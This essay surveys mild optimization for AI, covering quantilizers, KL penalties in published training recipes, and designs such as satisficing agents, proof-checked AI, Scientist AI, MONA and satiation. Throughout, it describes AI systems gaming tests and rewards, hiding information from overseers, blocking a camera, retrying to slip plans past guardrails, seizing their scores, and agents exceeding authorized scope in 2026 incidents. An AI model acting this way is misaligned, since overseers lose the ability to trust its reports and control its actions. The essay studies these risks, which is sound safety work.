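The claim that danger grows as fast as power seems right only for very hard tasks. Suppose 1 percent of a model's answers solve a problem, one in a million is disastrous, and the proxy gives both kinds high scores. With 300 draws, the chance that at least one answer solves the problem is 95 percent, and the chance of a disaster is at most 0.03 percent. If solutions are as rare as disasters, no number of draws makes a solution likely while keeping a disaster unlikely. Quantilizing is therefore useful for making a model reliable at tasks it already sometimes gets right, but much less useful for the scientific breakthroughs that Jermyn had in mind.

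### Trees, chains of reasoning and retries

The cap of n applies when the system draws n complete outputs and returns one. Many search methods instead choose among partial outputs, extend the best and choose again. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* compares the two approaches in a simple model, where an answer has m independent steps and its reward is the average of the steps' rewards. In this model, exact KL-penalized policies give the same result whether applied to single steps or to whole answers, but best-of-n does not.

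If an answer has ten steps, each with a reward spread evenly between 0 and 1, drawing 16 whole answers and keeping the best gives an average reward per step of about 0.66. Drawing 16 candidates for each step and keeping the best gives 0.94 with the same 160 steps of sampling. However, the KL divergence is ten times as large, at 18.4 nats, and the largest density ratio rises from 16 to 16¹⁰, or about a trillion. In a tree search, the cap on this ratio is the number of complete paths in the full tree, including those the search prunes.

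The danger of such a search depends on how many unlikely steps a harm requires. If one bad step is enough, choosing among 16 candidates at every step makes the harm at most about 16 times more likely. If the harm requires several unlikely steps, as with a plan whose parts each look ordinary, these factors multiply. This is Taylor's problem of repeated choices, occurring within a single answer. Scoring only complete answers avoids it but takes far more draws to reach the same reward.

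Counting draws can entirely miss search that happens within a long chain of reasoning. A model may consider twenty plans, criticize them and present the best, and this counts as one draw with no divergence from the model. If the reasoning model is the base distribution, designers have to trust its internal search as well as its answers. If they trust only an earlier model that answers directly, they need to know how likely that model was to give the final answer, which they cannot work out from the number of chains sampled.

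When an agent retries a task, its failed attempts have already affected the world, unlike the discarded samples in best-of-n. If a sampler drafts 16 emails and sends one, the expected harm is at most 16 times that of sending a single draft. An agent that makes 16 independent attempts at changing a live database causes about 16 times the expected harm of one attempt, because all of them happen. In practice the attempts aren't independent, since an agent that remembers nine failures will try something unusual on the tenth attempt. A base distribution built from people's first attempts gives little information about whether that is safe.

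Retrying until a test passes is also a problem when the task is impossible. Suppose an agent fools the test once in 1,000 attempts. If it also succeeds honestly in 40 percent of attempts, only about one pass in 400 is false, but if the task is impossible, every pass is false. On an impossible task, the chance of a false pass is 2 percent with a limit of 20 attempts and 63 percent with a limit of 1,000. A limit on retries is therefore a simple form of mild optimization, and it matters most when honest success is unlikely, which is also when developers are most tempted to lift it.

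### Training on the selected outputs

Developers can avoid the extra computation of repeated sampling by training a model to imitate the outputs that selection would have chosen. When Gui and colleagues tried this on a dialogue task with n = 8, training only on the best of each eight responses barely improved the model. Their method, BoNBoN, also uses the worst response. Best-of-n sampling widens the gap between the log probabilities of the best and worst responses by (n − 1)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)) on average, or about 18 nats for n = 8. BoNBoN trains the model toward that value, which gives the amount of optimization a definite target. The resulting model won far more often against the base model than models trained with other methods did for a similar change in response length.

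One round of perfect imitation would preserve the cap of n, but repeated rounds multiply it. If a model already behaves like best-of-16, the best of 16 draws from it is equivalent to the best of 256 draws from the original. After three rounds the model behaves like best-of-4096, though each training prompt has required only 48 draws. This largely answers Jermyn's objection about compute, but it also means that compute no longer discourages developers from optimizing far beyond the base distribution. Real imitation is also imperfect, so a trained network may give substantial probability to outputs that nobody sampled or scored, and the argument for the cap doesn't cover those.

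In the discussion of *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a commenter proposed feeding the model's outputs back into its training data as a possible safety measure. The work it produced when asked to imitate a fairly good biologist would gradually improve, so nobody would have to ask for the best biologist imaginable. Jermyn thought this might be better than asking directly for superhuman work, because the model might be less likely to switch suddenly to imitating a deceptive AI. But he didn't find it very comforting, since a continuous path could also lead from an average human to a dangerous model.

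## What the training recipes of released models do

Published training recipes show how far developers limit optimization in practice, but they are only observational evidence of what those limits do. A developer may report that it removed the KL penalty and that the model performed well, but it usually changed several other settings too and seldom repeats the run with the penalty left in.

### A penalty for an unreliable reward model

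OpenAI set the early pattern with InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on contractor-written answers, then applied RLHF with a per-token KL penalty for departing from the fine-tuned model. The penalty's stated purpose was "to mitigate overoptimization of the reward model", which is the purpose of mild optimization.

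OpenAI had good reason to distrust the reward model. In one test, reward models predicted the choices of labelers outside their training data with 69.6 percent accuracy, while guessing would give 50 percent.

Performance on some public benchmarks fell despite the penalty, so OpenAI added a term that kept training the model on its original pretraining text. OpenAI had also chosen the starting point, a fine-tuned model, by its reward-model score, so some selection for the proxy had taken place before anyone began measuring KL divergence.

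*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) usually set the KL penalty coefficient to 0.05. Lowering it to 0.0325 improved results with 70-billion-parameter reward models but not with smaller ones. The paper attributes this to better reward models being harder to overoptimize. This agrees with Taylor's worst-case argument, in which designers stay closer to the base distribution the less they trust the proxy.

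### Reasoning models weaken or drop it

Reasoning models write out their working at length before they answer, and developers train many of them on problems whose answers a program can check. The Chinese company DeepSeek described an influential recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The recipe used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. DeepSeek kept a KL penalty but set its coefficient to 0.001. In an idealized training process where 40 percent of answers are accepted at the start, that coefficient allows a KL divergence of up to 600 nats.

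DeepSeek also replaced the reference policy with the latest model every 400 steps. Its first reasoning model, R1-Zero, trained for 10,400 steps, or 26 such periods. In theory, the best policy after 26 periods is the same as the best policy under a penalty with a fixed reference policy and a coefficient of about 0.00004. By the end, the penalty applied to differences from a version of the model at most 400 steps old.

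This looseness suited DeepSeek, which suspected that human patterns of reasoning might limit what a model could discover. So it trained R1-Zero without first showing it examples of human-style reasoning. A quantilizer relies on the opposite assumption, that it is good to stay close to familiar human behaviour. R1-Zero became much better at mathematics, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. In the next model, DeepSeek corrected the mixing by adding a reward for using one language, which slightly reduced performance.

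Other developers removed the penalty altogether. ByteDance and its academic partners did so in *DAPO* (2025), arguing that the restriction is unnecessary because a model learning long reasoning can move far from its starting point. The French company Mistral did so in *Magistral* (2025) because the model diverged substantially despite the penalty, and running a copy of the reference model took too much computation.

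The divergence argument is weak as a safety argument. If a policy moves far from its starting point despite a penalty, the penalty was too loose, but a tighter one might still have been useful. DAPO doesn't test this, because its breakdown of the techniques that raised the score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from 30 to 50 has no separate entry for removing the penalty.

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) give a better reason for setting the penalty's coefficient to zero. A program that checks answers does not become less accurate as the model's writing changes, so the penalty no longer serves its original purpose. They add that removing it saves memory and computation and may improve performance.

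*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) later took a position between these, keeping the KL term in its objective but varying its strength by domain. It reports that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which describes a model for science and mathematics problems, dropped the penalty because two copies of the model would not fit in the memory of its two graphics processors. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) trains separate experts with GRPO, then trains a single model to imitate them, using KL divergence to measure how far the model is from the experts. This KL term pulls the final model towards policies that reinforcement learning has already optimized, so it doesn't limit their optimization.

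| Recipe | Year | KL penalty | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | 2022 | Kept, relative to the fine-tuned model | To reduce overoptimization of the reward model |
| *Unpacking DPO and PPO* | 2024 | 0.05, or 0.0325 with the largest reward models | Better reward models are harder to overoptimize |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | 2025 | 0.001, with a new reference every 400 steps | None given alongside the settings |
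| *DAPO* | 2025 | 0 | Long-reasoning models can move far from the start anyway |
| Liu and colleagues | 2025 | 0 | Rule-based checkers stay accurate; saves memory and computation |
| *Magistral* | 2025 | 0 | The policy diverges anyway; the reference model costs too much |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | 2025 | Varies by domain; weak or zero for mathematics | Different domains benefit from different strengths |
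| *Aryabhata 2* | 2026 | 0 | Not enough memory for a reference model |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | 2026 | KL loss between the final model and its expert teachers | To combine the experts' skills |

Most of the reasons concern performance or cost. Only the two earliest recipes and Liu's argument address whether the reward can be trusted, and no recipe is designed to bound the chance of a rare disaster.

Some developers have kept a KL penalty because training fails without it. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that removing the penalty easily led to collapse, and that a coefficient as small as 0.0001 prevented this. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) found that GRPO without a KL penalty also collapsed when models trained from scratch received only sparse rewards. The penalty in that experiment measured distance from the policy that had generated the latest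 data. Penalties like these stabilize training but don't keep a model near a trusted distribution, because they are too weak or their reference policy changes too often.

### When the penalty pulls the wrong way

A KL term in the objective doesn't guarantee that training reduces KL divergence in the intended way. Developers cannot add up the divergence over every possible output, so they estimate it from the tokens they sample. Let x be a token's probability under the reference policy divided by its probability under the current one. The formula in *DeepSeek-R1* is

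x − log x − 1.

This averages to the right number on samples from the current policy. But training uses the estimate's gradient, which *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports is biased when the samples come from an older policy. Suppose the reference policy gives a token a probability of 0.1 and the current policy gives it 0.0001, so x is 1,000. The uncorrected formula pushes the token's probability back up with a weight of 999. DeepSeek's correction reduces that weight to about 6.9 if the older policy gave the token the same probability as the current one. According to DeepSeek, the oversized weights made updates noisy, and the accumulated noise lowered the quality of the model's outputs.

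The opposite case, where training has made a token more likely, is more important for mild optimization. If the token is now 10,000 times likelier than it was under the reference policy, the uncorrected formula pushes it down with a weight of just under 1, while the corrected one uses about 9.2. The uncorrected formula therefore penalizes the model heavily for losing behaviour but only lightly for gaining behaviour that used to be rare.

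On fresh samples, the uncorrected formula has the same average effect as penalizing the divergence of the reference policy from the current policy, the reverse of the usual direction. Raising the probability of a one-in-a-million event to 48 percent produces a divergence of 5.9 nats in the usual direction but only about 0.65 in reverse. Two recipes with the same coefficient can therefore give very different protection against a rare exploit.

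### What checkable rewards changed

When a mathematics problem has one numerical answer, a program can compare the model's answer with the correct one, no matter how strange the reasoning looks. Liu and colleagues' argument for dropping the penalty seems right for such tasks. It also fits experiments by Ackermann and colleagues, in which the penalty lowered a small model's accuracy when a program graded the answers.

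However, a program checks only what its designers specified, and building the checker can introduce errors. *Magistral* describes how Mistral prepared tests for programming problems. If none of the collected solutions passed a test but enough of them agreed on the output, Mistral assumed the test was wrong and replaced its expected answer with the most common one among the solutions. This probably repaired many bad tests, but it could also make a common mistake the expected answer, which training would then reward.

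Models can also exploit rules about format. In the visual-spatial experiments, a model sometimes skipped its observations by submitting an empty reasoning section before its answer. After the researchers added a reward for length, some outputs contained extra empty sections. A stronger KL penalty might have delayed this exploitation, but a better format check would fix its cause.

Developers still use learned rewards for tasks that no program can grade. *DeepSeek-V3.2* uses a model to grade general tasks against a separate list of criteria for each prompt, and *DeepSeek-V4* describes reward models tailored to each domain's success criteria. The case for removing the penalty is much weaker here, because these graders can be wrong about unfamiliar outputs. That makes DeepSeek's choice to vary the penalty by domain sensible, though the company presents it as a finding about performance.

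### What still restrains the policy

Removing the penalty leaves several other limits in place. The most common is *clipping*, which limits how much training can gain from any one batch of samples. In *DAPO*, training stops raising the probability of a token in a successful answer once that probability is 28 percent higher than when the model generated the batch. For example, a token's probability can rise from 0.01 to about 0.0128.

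Clipping resembles a quantilizer's cap on the density ratio, but the reference point moves with every batch, so clipping limits how fast probabilities change and not how much they change in total. If each batch can raise a token's probability by 28 percent, a token with a probability of one in a million could approach certainty after 56 batches. The first reinforcement-learning stage of *DeepSeek-R1* allowed an elevenfold increase per batch, which would require only six batches.

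The DAPO team also loosened the cap, which most implementations set at 20 percent. They found that at this setting, unlikely tokens had little room to become likelier, and the model's answers to some questions became nearly identical. The safety guarantee of a cap on the density ratio comes from restricting rare actions most, but this is a drawback for developers who want a model to discover unusual solutions.

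Small learning rates also make the policy change more slowly. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model's weights, was one millionth in DAPO and three millionths in DeepSeek-R1. Many small steps can still change a model a lot, and R1-Zero was trained for 10,400 steps.

Sampling provides some protection, because training can't reinforce an output that the model never produces. But R1-Zero generated 512 outputs per step, about 5.3 million in total. A behaviour that occurred once in a million outputs would turn up about five times on average, even if training never made it more common. If it scored well, training could reinforce it.

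Early stopping is the clearest deliberate restraint in the reasoning recipes. DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for R1's reasoning tasks because it had seen models exploit them in large-scale training. It did use them for helpfulness and harmlessness, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because it found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. DeepSeek thus applied mild optimization to the part of the reward it trusted least. Gao and colleagues had found that a KL penalty acted much like early stopping, so a short run may lose little by having a weak penalty. However, a step limit that works for one reward model may be too generous for another.

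### RL's Razor

Reinforcement learning may also favour solutions near the starting model even without a penalty for moving away from it. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate supplied answers. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model to pick up a can. The reinforcement-learning runs used GRPO with a simple reward for success and no KL term.

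Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning could reach similar performance on a new task, but supervised fine-tuning caused substantial forgetting, while the models trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly all their performance on unrelated benchmarks. The amount of forgetting closely followed the KL divergence between the starting model and the trained one, measured on the new task. A simple curve based on that divergence explained 71 percent of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96 percent in a small image-recognition experiment.

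The image experiment also helped separate the effect of KL divergence from that of the training method. A network had to label images of digits as odd or even, and any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image, so many different patterns of answers were perfectly accurate. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which of these patterns was closest to the original network and trained another network to imitate it. That network forgot even less than the one trained by reinforcement learning. Staying close to the original network seems to be what preserves old skills, and reinforcement learning tends to stay close because it learns from the model's own outputs.

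This tendency is related to quantilization. When a checker either accepts or rejects an answer, the policy closest to the starting model, among those that always earn the reward, is the one that rejection sampling would produce. That policy is a quantilizer with q equal to the starting model's acceptance rate. If the checker accepts 20 percent of the starting model's answers, no answer becomes more than five times as likely. If it accepts one in 10,000, an accepted answer can become 10,000 times as likely, so this implicit limit would be loosest on the hardest tasks.

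Real training only tends towards that policy. Reinforcement learning can keep a model closer to its starting point than supervised fine-tuning does and still move it a long way. The developers of DAPO and Magistral saw such large movements in their own models. Magistral's results also agree with the finding about forgetting, since training without a penalty, using reinforcement learning on text, maintained or improved the model's ability to understand images, follow instructions and call tools.

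Retaining skills also doesn't ensure that a model avoids rare harm. Shenfeld and colleagues predict forgetting from the divergence of the starting model from the trained one, and a newly learned exploit barely changes the divergence measured in that direction. A model could keep its benchmark scores and still have learned to cheat in unusual situations. If the only way to earn a high reward is to exploit an error in the proxy, even the high-scoring policy closest to the starting model will exploit it.

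### Closed models and the incidents of 2026

These recipes come mostly from developers who release their models' weights, and closed laboratories publish much less. OpenAI published InstructGPT's full training objective in 2022. Three years later, the DAPO team complained that key details of leading reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, remained hidden. The move away from the KL penalty is well documented for open models, but closed laboratories may not have made the same choice.

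That gap makes it hard to interpret the 2026 cases in which AI agents exceeded their authorized scope. In August, OpenAI concluded in a technical report that a swarm of its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

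Neither case tests mild optimization. A test would compare versions of one model trained under tighter and looser limits and count how often each overstepped. An agent may exceed its scope because training pushed a score too hard, but unclear instructions or weak technical barriers could also contribute, and the overstepping alone doesn't show which mattered most.

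## Designs for AI limited by task, by proof or by having no goals

A KL penalty limits how far training moves a model from its starting point. Other designs limit the size of the task, require a proof to accompany each action, or use a system that makes predictions but has no goals. Most of these designs exist only as mathematics or small experiments.

### A task with an end

Yudkowsky's version of task-limited AI restricts the jobs the system is given. Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* contrasts two kinds of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad, human-like abilities. A "Sovereign" makes its own long-term plans, while a task-based AGI carries out short-term goals that its users give it. A suitable task is one the system can finish once and for all, within a limited space and time and with limited effort.

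Arbital's test case is to paint all the cars on Earth pink. The system shouldn't paint everything pink to make sure no car is missed, or use cheaper white paint that looks pink under pink light. It should ask its users before it develops new technology or takes more resources. It also needs an abort button that stops both the system and any machines it has built.

A small task doesn't guarantee a small effort. Suppose the task is to fill one cauldron, and the system scores 1 for a full cauldron and 0 otherwise. After filling it, the system is 99 percent sure of success, and each further check halves the remaining doubt. The first check adds half a percentage point to the expected score and the tenth adds about a thousandth of a percentage point, but the gain never reaches zero. A system that maximizes its expected score will keep checking, and it has a reason to stop anyone who might empty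 the cauldron.

Penalizing effort gives the system a reason to stop. If each check deducts a millionth of the full score, the system stops after 13 checks. But as with other limits on effort, the system can avoid the penalty by building a helper, unless the helper's work counts too. Arbital lists preventing this as an open problem, along with stopping a mild optimizer from searching for every loophole in its limits.

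Some other parts Arbital proposes would also keep a system close to familiar behaviour. A *conservative concept* is a simple category that admits as few things as possible. If a system learns that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category and 4, 14 and 28 don't, it should settle on "odd numbers between 3 and 19" rather than all odd numbers. A conservative planner asked for a burrito would cook one rather than build it with nanotechnology. This approach depends on good examples, much as a quantilizer depends on its base distribution.

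In the discussion below the entry, a commenter argued that people should simply reject plans with huge side effects and let the system learn from the rejections. Someone replied that it might be impossible to test whether such learning works until a failure would be disastrous. The commenter also described a robot that had learned to recognize a block in a slot and then to reproduce that result, but it held the block where it only appeared, on camera, to be in the slot. Giving the robot data on its joint positions fixed the problem, but in that case the engineers could see what had gone wrong.

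### Targets passed from step to step

Agents in Heitzig's SatisfIA project aim for a target range instead of a maximum. The project's example is a climate-managing AI that must keep warming between zero and two degrees without reducing global GDP. The target can also be a range of probabilities. An agent that must fill the cauldron with a probability between 90 and 95 percent would miss its target if extra checking raised that probability above 95 percent.

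In the simplest version, the agent must make the expected value of a single measure equal a given number. Suppose a robot should bring home 2.5 apples on average. At the market it can buy three apples or six. Walking always gets it there in time, but the bus does so only with probability 2/3, and otherwise the robot comes home with nothing.

| First action | Lowest expected number of apples | Highest expected number of apples |
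|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |
| Take the bus | 2 | 4 |
| Walk | 3 | 6 |

The algorithm works as follows:

1. Work backward from the end to find the range of expected totals that each action and each situation can still reach.
2. Give each action its own target, which is the value in its range closest to the current target.
3. Pick one action whose own target is no higher than the current target and one whose own target is no lower. Choose between them at random, with probabilities that make the average equal the current target.
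4. See what happens, place the new target at the same relative position in the new range, and repeat.

Taking the bus can yield an average of exactly 2.5 apples, so the robot may simply take it. The target is a quarter of the way from 2 to 4. If the bus arrives in time, the range at the market is 3 to 6, and a quarter of the way up is 3.75. The robot buys six apples with a probability of 1/4 and three with a probability of 3/4. Since it reaches the market in time two times in three, it brings home 2.5 on average. It could also have chosen at random between staying at home and walking. Walking has a target of 3, so it would walk five times in six and then buy three apples.

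If the model of the world is correct and has no loops, this method meets any target that was reachable at the start. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, extend it to several measures at once. For example, a user can ask for ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, at no more than one euro each. The agent uses a simple shape whose corners are the results of a few reference policies (four policies for three measures), so it doesn't have to work out every reachable combination. Their numerical tests on random decision trees measured how many policies the agent has to try before it finds suitable corners, but did not measure safety.

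The guarantee covers only averages, so it can permit a small chance of disaster. Suppose the agent in the stock-trading example must earn an expected profit of 12 over two days. It buys the index fund on the first day, which earns 4 and leaves a target of 8. On the second day, it could meet that target by picking shares with probability 2/3 and trading on the price gap with probability 1/3. It could also meet the target by holding cash with probability 0.992 and causing a crash with probability 0.008, but the expected true value of that mixture is about −800.

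The risk of a crash depends heavily on how the agent chooses candidate actions in step 3. If it picks them uniformly at random, it causes a crash on the second day about once in 460 tries, compared with about once in 19 million if it draws them from the human trader's distribution. The target also lowers the risk, but most of the protection comes from the base distribution.

Dima and colleagues suggest several safety criteria for choosing the candidates. One is to keep the variance of the result low, and another is to stay close to a default policy, measured by KL divergence. A third is to keep *disordering potential* low, meaning how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it tried. This keeps the agent away from positions where a malfunction could do great damage. Because these measures are imperfect proxies, Dima and colleagues advise using them to shift the odds of a random choice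 rather than strictly minimizing them.

Simple criteria meant to keep an agent's actions moderate can lead to extreme ones. Suppose an agent has a week to collect 14 apples and can harvest or eat at most six a day. A rule that keeps the agent's remaining target near the middle of the reachable range makes it harvest six apples on each of the first two days. A rule that keeps each day's harvest moderate makes it do nothing for four days, after which it must harvest six on each of the last two. Adding the two rules together still produces the maximum harvest on the first day. Criteria that cover more future steps might avoid this, but they take more computation.

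The method's main weakness is that it relies on an accurate world model, which nobody has for open-ended tasks. Delegation is also unsolved, because an agent could meet its own target by setting another system to maximize something. A rule against this was outside the project's scope in 2024.

Heitzig has since returned to a form of maximization. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose an AI that softly maximizes human power, meaning people's ability to reach a wide range of possible goals. The AI needs a model of how people would act if they had a given goal, but it doesn't need to know which goals they have. With the suggested settings, a person's power is

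log₂ (sum of squared chances of reaching each goal),

where goals that take longer to reach count for less. Ignoring delays, a person who can reach any of four goals for certain has 2 bits of power. If one of the goals is already met and the other three are coin tosses, the figure is about 0.8 bits. The formula for a whole population gives the most weight to people with the least power.

This is a large change, because SatisfIA began from the premise that a highly capable AI must never maximize any function of the state of the world. Optimization is now limited only by a soft choice rule, which makes high-scoring actions more likely but does not always select the best one. The power measure is also a new proxy. Heitzig and Potham argue that it would make an AI accept correction. However, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), a precursor with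 a small gridworld experiment, warns that such an agent might manipulate people's beliefs or sometimes refuse a pause. The 2026 paper is theoretical and leaves empirical tests to a companion paper.

### Proof before action

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes systems that come with a quantitative safety guarantee. Such a system needs three things besides the AI. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* proves that the AI meets the specification in that model, or proves a limit on the chance that it won't.

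Translating a program from C to Rust is one of the more manageable examples. The specification requires the new program to behave like the old one and to lack certain security flaws. The world model describes the possible inputs and what an attacker can do. A language model writes the translation, and if the verifier accepts the proof, people can use the translation without trusting the language model.

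The paper rates verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10, and ordinary testing ranks low. Only the top three levels give the strong guarantees the approach calls for. They require a known limit on how many cases the checks have missed, or a proven upper bound on the probability of failure.

Mild optimization appears in this design in a footnote. Any score in a specification must have an upper limit so that the system can satisfy the specification completely, which is meant to "relieve optimisation pressure". This is close to satisficing. The framework does not otherwise restrict how developers build or train the AI. Even a maximizer would be acceptable if the verifier let through only safe outputs.

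A proof would make further mildness unnecessary if the world model and the specification were both right. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that is provably safe for n steps should be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of 0.1 percent and 1,000 steps, this lower bound is only 37 percent.

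Strong optimization could make the real figure worse, because the formula treats the error rate as fixed. An AI that searches hard for high-scoring verified plans will favour those that pass because the model is wrong, just as a maximizer favours actions the proxy overrates. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that Goodhart's law also applies to specifications, so a specification may have to be highly accurate. Designers could reduce this risk by quantilizing among the verified plans, in which case proof and mild optimization would complement each other.

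Critics may object that the world is too complex to model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. They also propose that the model allow a set of possible behaviours for each person, and that the safety proof cover all of them. This avoids having to predict people exactly, but if the set is broad, very few useful plans may be provably safe.

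The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is the Safeguarded AI programme of ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The programme set out in 2024 to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the programme had stopped choosing a team to develop specialized machine learning because frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and many of the abilities he wanted to fund would probably arrive anyway.

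Dalrymple has since become a technical advisor, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page names Nora Ammann as the new head of the programme. In the May 2026 revision of the programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann says that £18 million moved from machine learning to tools for modelling and proof, and that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper is less likely than before. The programme now focuses on helping AI agents produce verified work, starting with cybersecurity, and ends in late 2027. It still accepts proposals in quarterly cycles, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page lists 31 October 2026 as the current cycle's cut-off.

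Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start, because verified software from an earlier US programme, including a small operating-system core called seL4, withstood sustained attempts to break into real systems, among them a helicopter. A proof checker is also a better proxy than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case, while a program can pass tests by handling only the tested cases.

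Proving that a program is correct is much easier than proving that an AI's conduct in the world is safe. As AI takes over finding proofs, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to inspect. The specification is the weakest part of the design, because nobody has a formal definition of harm that covers everything a general assistant might do.

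### Prediction without goals

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose building an AI without goals to avoid the problem of it pursuing a flawed one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* calls this design Scientist AI. One part generates theories that could explain the available data, and another uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop the idea.

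A Scientist AI considers many theories instead of committing to the most likely one. Suppose two theories fit the data equally well, one implying that a new drug is harmless and the other that it kills 20 percent of patients. The right estimate of the risk is 10 percent, but a system that settled on a single theory might report zero. Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Bengio, describe how a neural network could learn to sample theories in proportion to their probability given the data. More training should bring the samples closer to the right proportions, so there is no obvious reason to limit optimization in this part of the system.

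Goal-directed behaviour could return through training if the system's predictions influence the events it is scored on. Suppose a bank has a 10 percent chance of failing, and the system is scored by a standard rule, the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. If it announces 10 percent, its average score is −0.33. If it announces 95 percent instead, customers might panic and make that figure accurate, which would raise the average score to −0.20. Training on real outcomes would then favour the announcement that causes the panic. Developers could try to avoid this by training the system to predict what would happen if nobody saw its answer, but they would have few chances to check such predictions.

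Maximization could also return through the way people use the system. Someone could ask the system how likely each of a million plans is to make them rich, then carry out the plan with the highest estimate. The system would have no goals, but the person and the system together would be a maximizer, with the system's estimates as the proxy.

Bengio and colleagues also propose using a Scientist AI as a guardrail that blocks another agent's action if the estimated chance of harm is too high. An agent that keeps proposing variations of a harmful plan may eventually get one through, just as an agent may retry until a faulty test passes. A guardrail therefore works best for an agent that isn't searching hard for a way past it, and limiting retries would help too. Scientist AI is still a research plan, and the 2025 paper does not test a complete system.

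### Looking one step ahead

Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval* (MONA) in 2025. It addresses multi-step schemes in which an early action looks harmless but lets the AI exploit its reward later.

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with the rewards that follow it, so it can reinforce the early steps of such a scheme. MONA cuts this connection. Training reinforces an action according to

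immediate reward + overseer's approval,

and ignores what the action leads to. The overseer's approval reflects a judgement of whether the action is likely to be useful later, so the agent can still learn sensible plans, but only plans whose steps look good to the overseer.

Suppose an agent writes tests for a program, then writes the program, and earns a reward if the program passes. Thorough tests lead to an average later reward of 0.6, and trivial tests to a reward of 1. Ordinary reinforcement learning will favour trivial tests. If an overseer rates thorough tests at 0.8 and trivial ones at 0.2, MONA will favour thorough tests, because it does not use the later reward to train the test-writing step.

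In one of the three experiments, a language model did a coding task of this kind, and ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests that were easy to pass. In the second, a language model handled loan applications in two steps, and ordinary training taught it to pass along sensitive information in a hidden form that the later step could exploit. The third was a gridworld where the agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the task after the first box, so an agent with ordinary training learned to block the camera and push in more. MONA prevented the exploits in all three settings without requiring the overseer to recognize them.

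These results are good evidence for the mechanism, but the language-model tasks had only two steps and the gridworld was very simple. MONA also shortens the horizon of optimization without weakening the optimization itself, so training will fully reinforce any single action that fools the overseer.

The overseer's approval is the weakest part of this design. An agent trained this way can't learn a good long-term strategy if the overseer doesn't see the value of its early steps, so it may perform worse than an ordinary agent. Developers could improve the overseer by showing it which past actions led to high rewards. But if the overseer then approves whatever worked before, the agent will again be rewarded for the later results of its early actions, and the multi-step schemes can return.

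### Satisfying cheap wants

A 2026 proposal assumes that training has already given an AI some unintended goals, and that developers can satisfy some of them with few resources. For example, an AI might want a high score from its grader and not care whether the score affects anything else. Developers would *satiate* this desire by giving the AI nearly the full score for each task unless they catch it undermining their control. They would add a small bonus for good work.

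Suppose an AI values only its score, which runs from 0 to 1. Honest work scores 0.5 on average, undetected cheating scores 1, and detected cheating scores 0. The AI does better on average by cheating whenever its chance of getting caught is below 50 percent. If developers guarantee 0.99 for any honest attempt, that chance must be below 1 percent. The same calculation applies to seizing control of the scores. But if the AI thinks there is a 10 percent chance that developers will break their promise and give it 0, it will prefer to seize control once its chance of success exceeds about 89 percent.

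Satisficing changes the AI's decision rule, whereas satiation keeps the rule and changes the AI's circumstances so that it has little left to gain and a lot to lose. An AI that maximizes its score can therefore be satiated without becoming a satisficer, and the plan relies on it continuing to work for the small bonus.

To find the right payment, developers would offer an AI a choice between a guaranteed payment and a gamble on something better, raising the payment until the AI preferred it. The proposal's author tried a rough version of this on Claude Opus 4.6, with a charity donation as the guaranteed option. The model mostly denied having preferences. It chose the donation in one trial and declined both options in the other. These two trials provide very little evidence about whether the method would work, since both were informal and one had a flaw in its wording.

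The weakest step is finding out what else the AI wants. If an AI cares mostly about its score but also has a weaker desire for long-term power, satisfying the first desire could leave the second to determine its behaviour. Satiation might also make an AI lazier if pursuing a high score had kept it working on hard problems. The author therefore thinks satiation is most useful for AI systems that mostly want to help and can't yet overpower their developers, but that cut corners in hard-to-check safety research because they want to score well. An AI vastly more powerful than humanity would probably not stay content with such rewards.

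## Why some researchers rely on it and others call it a stopgap

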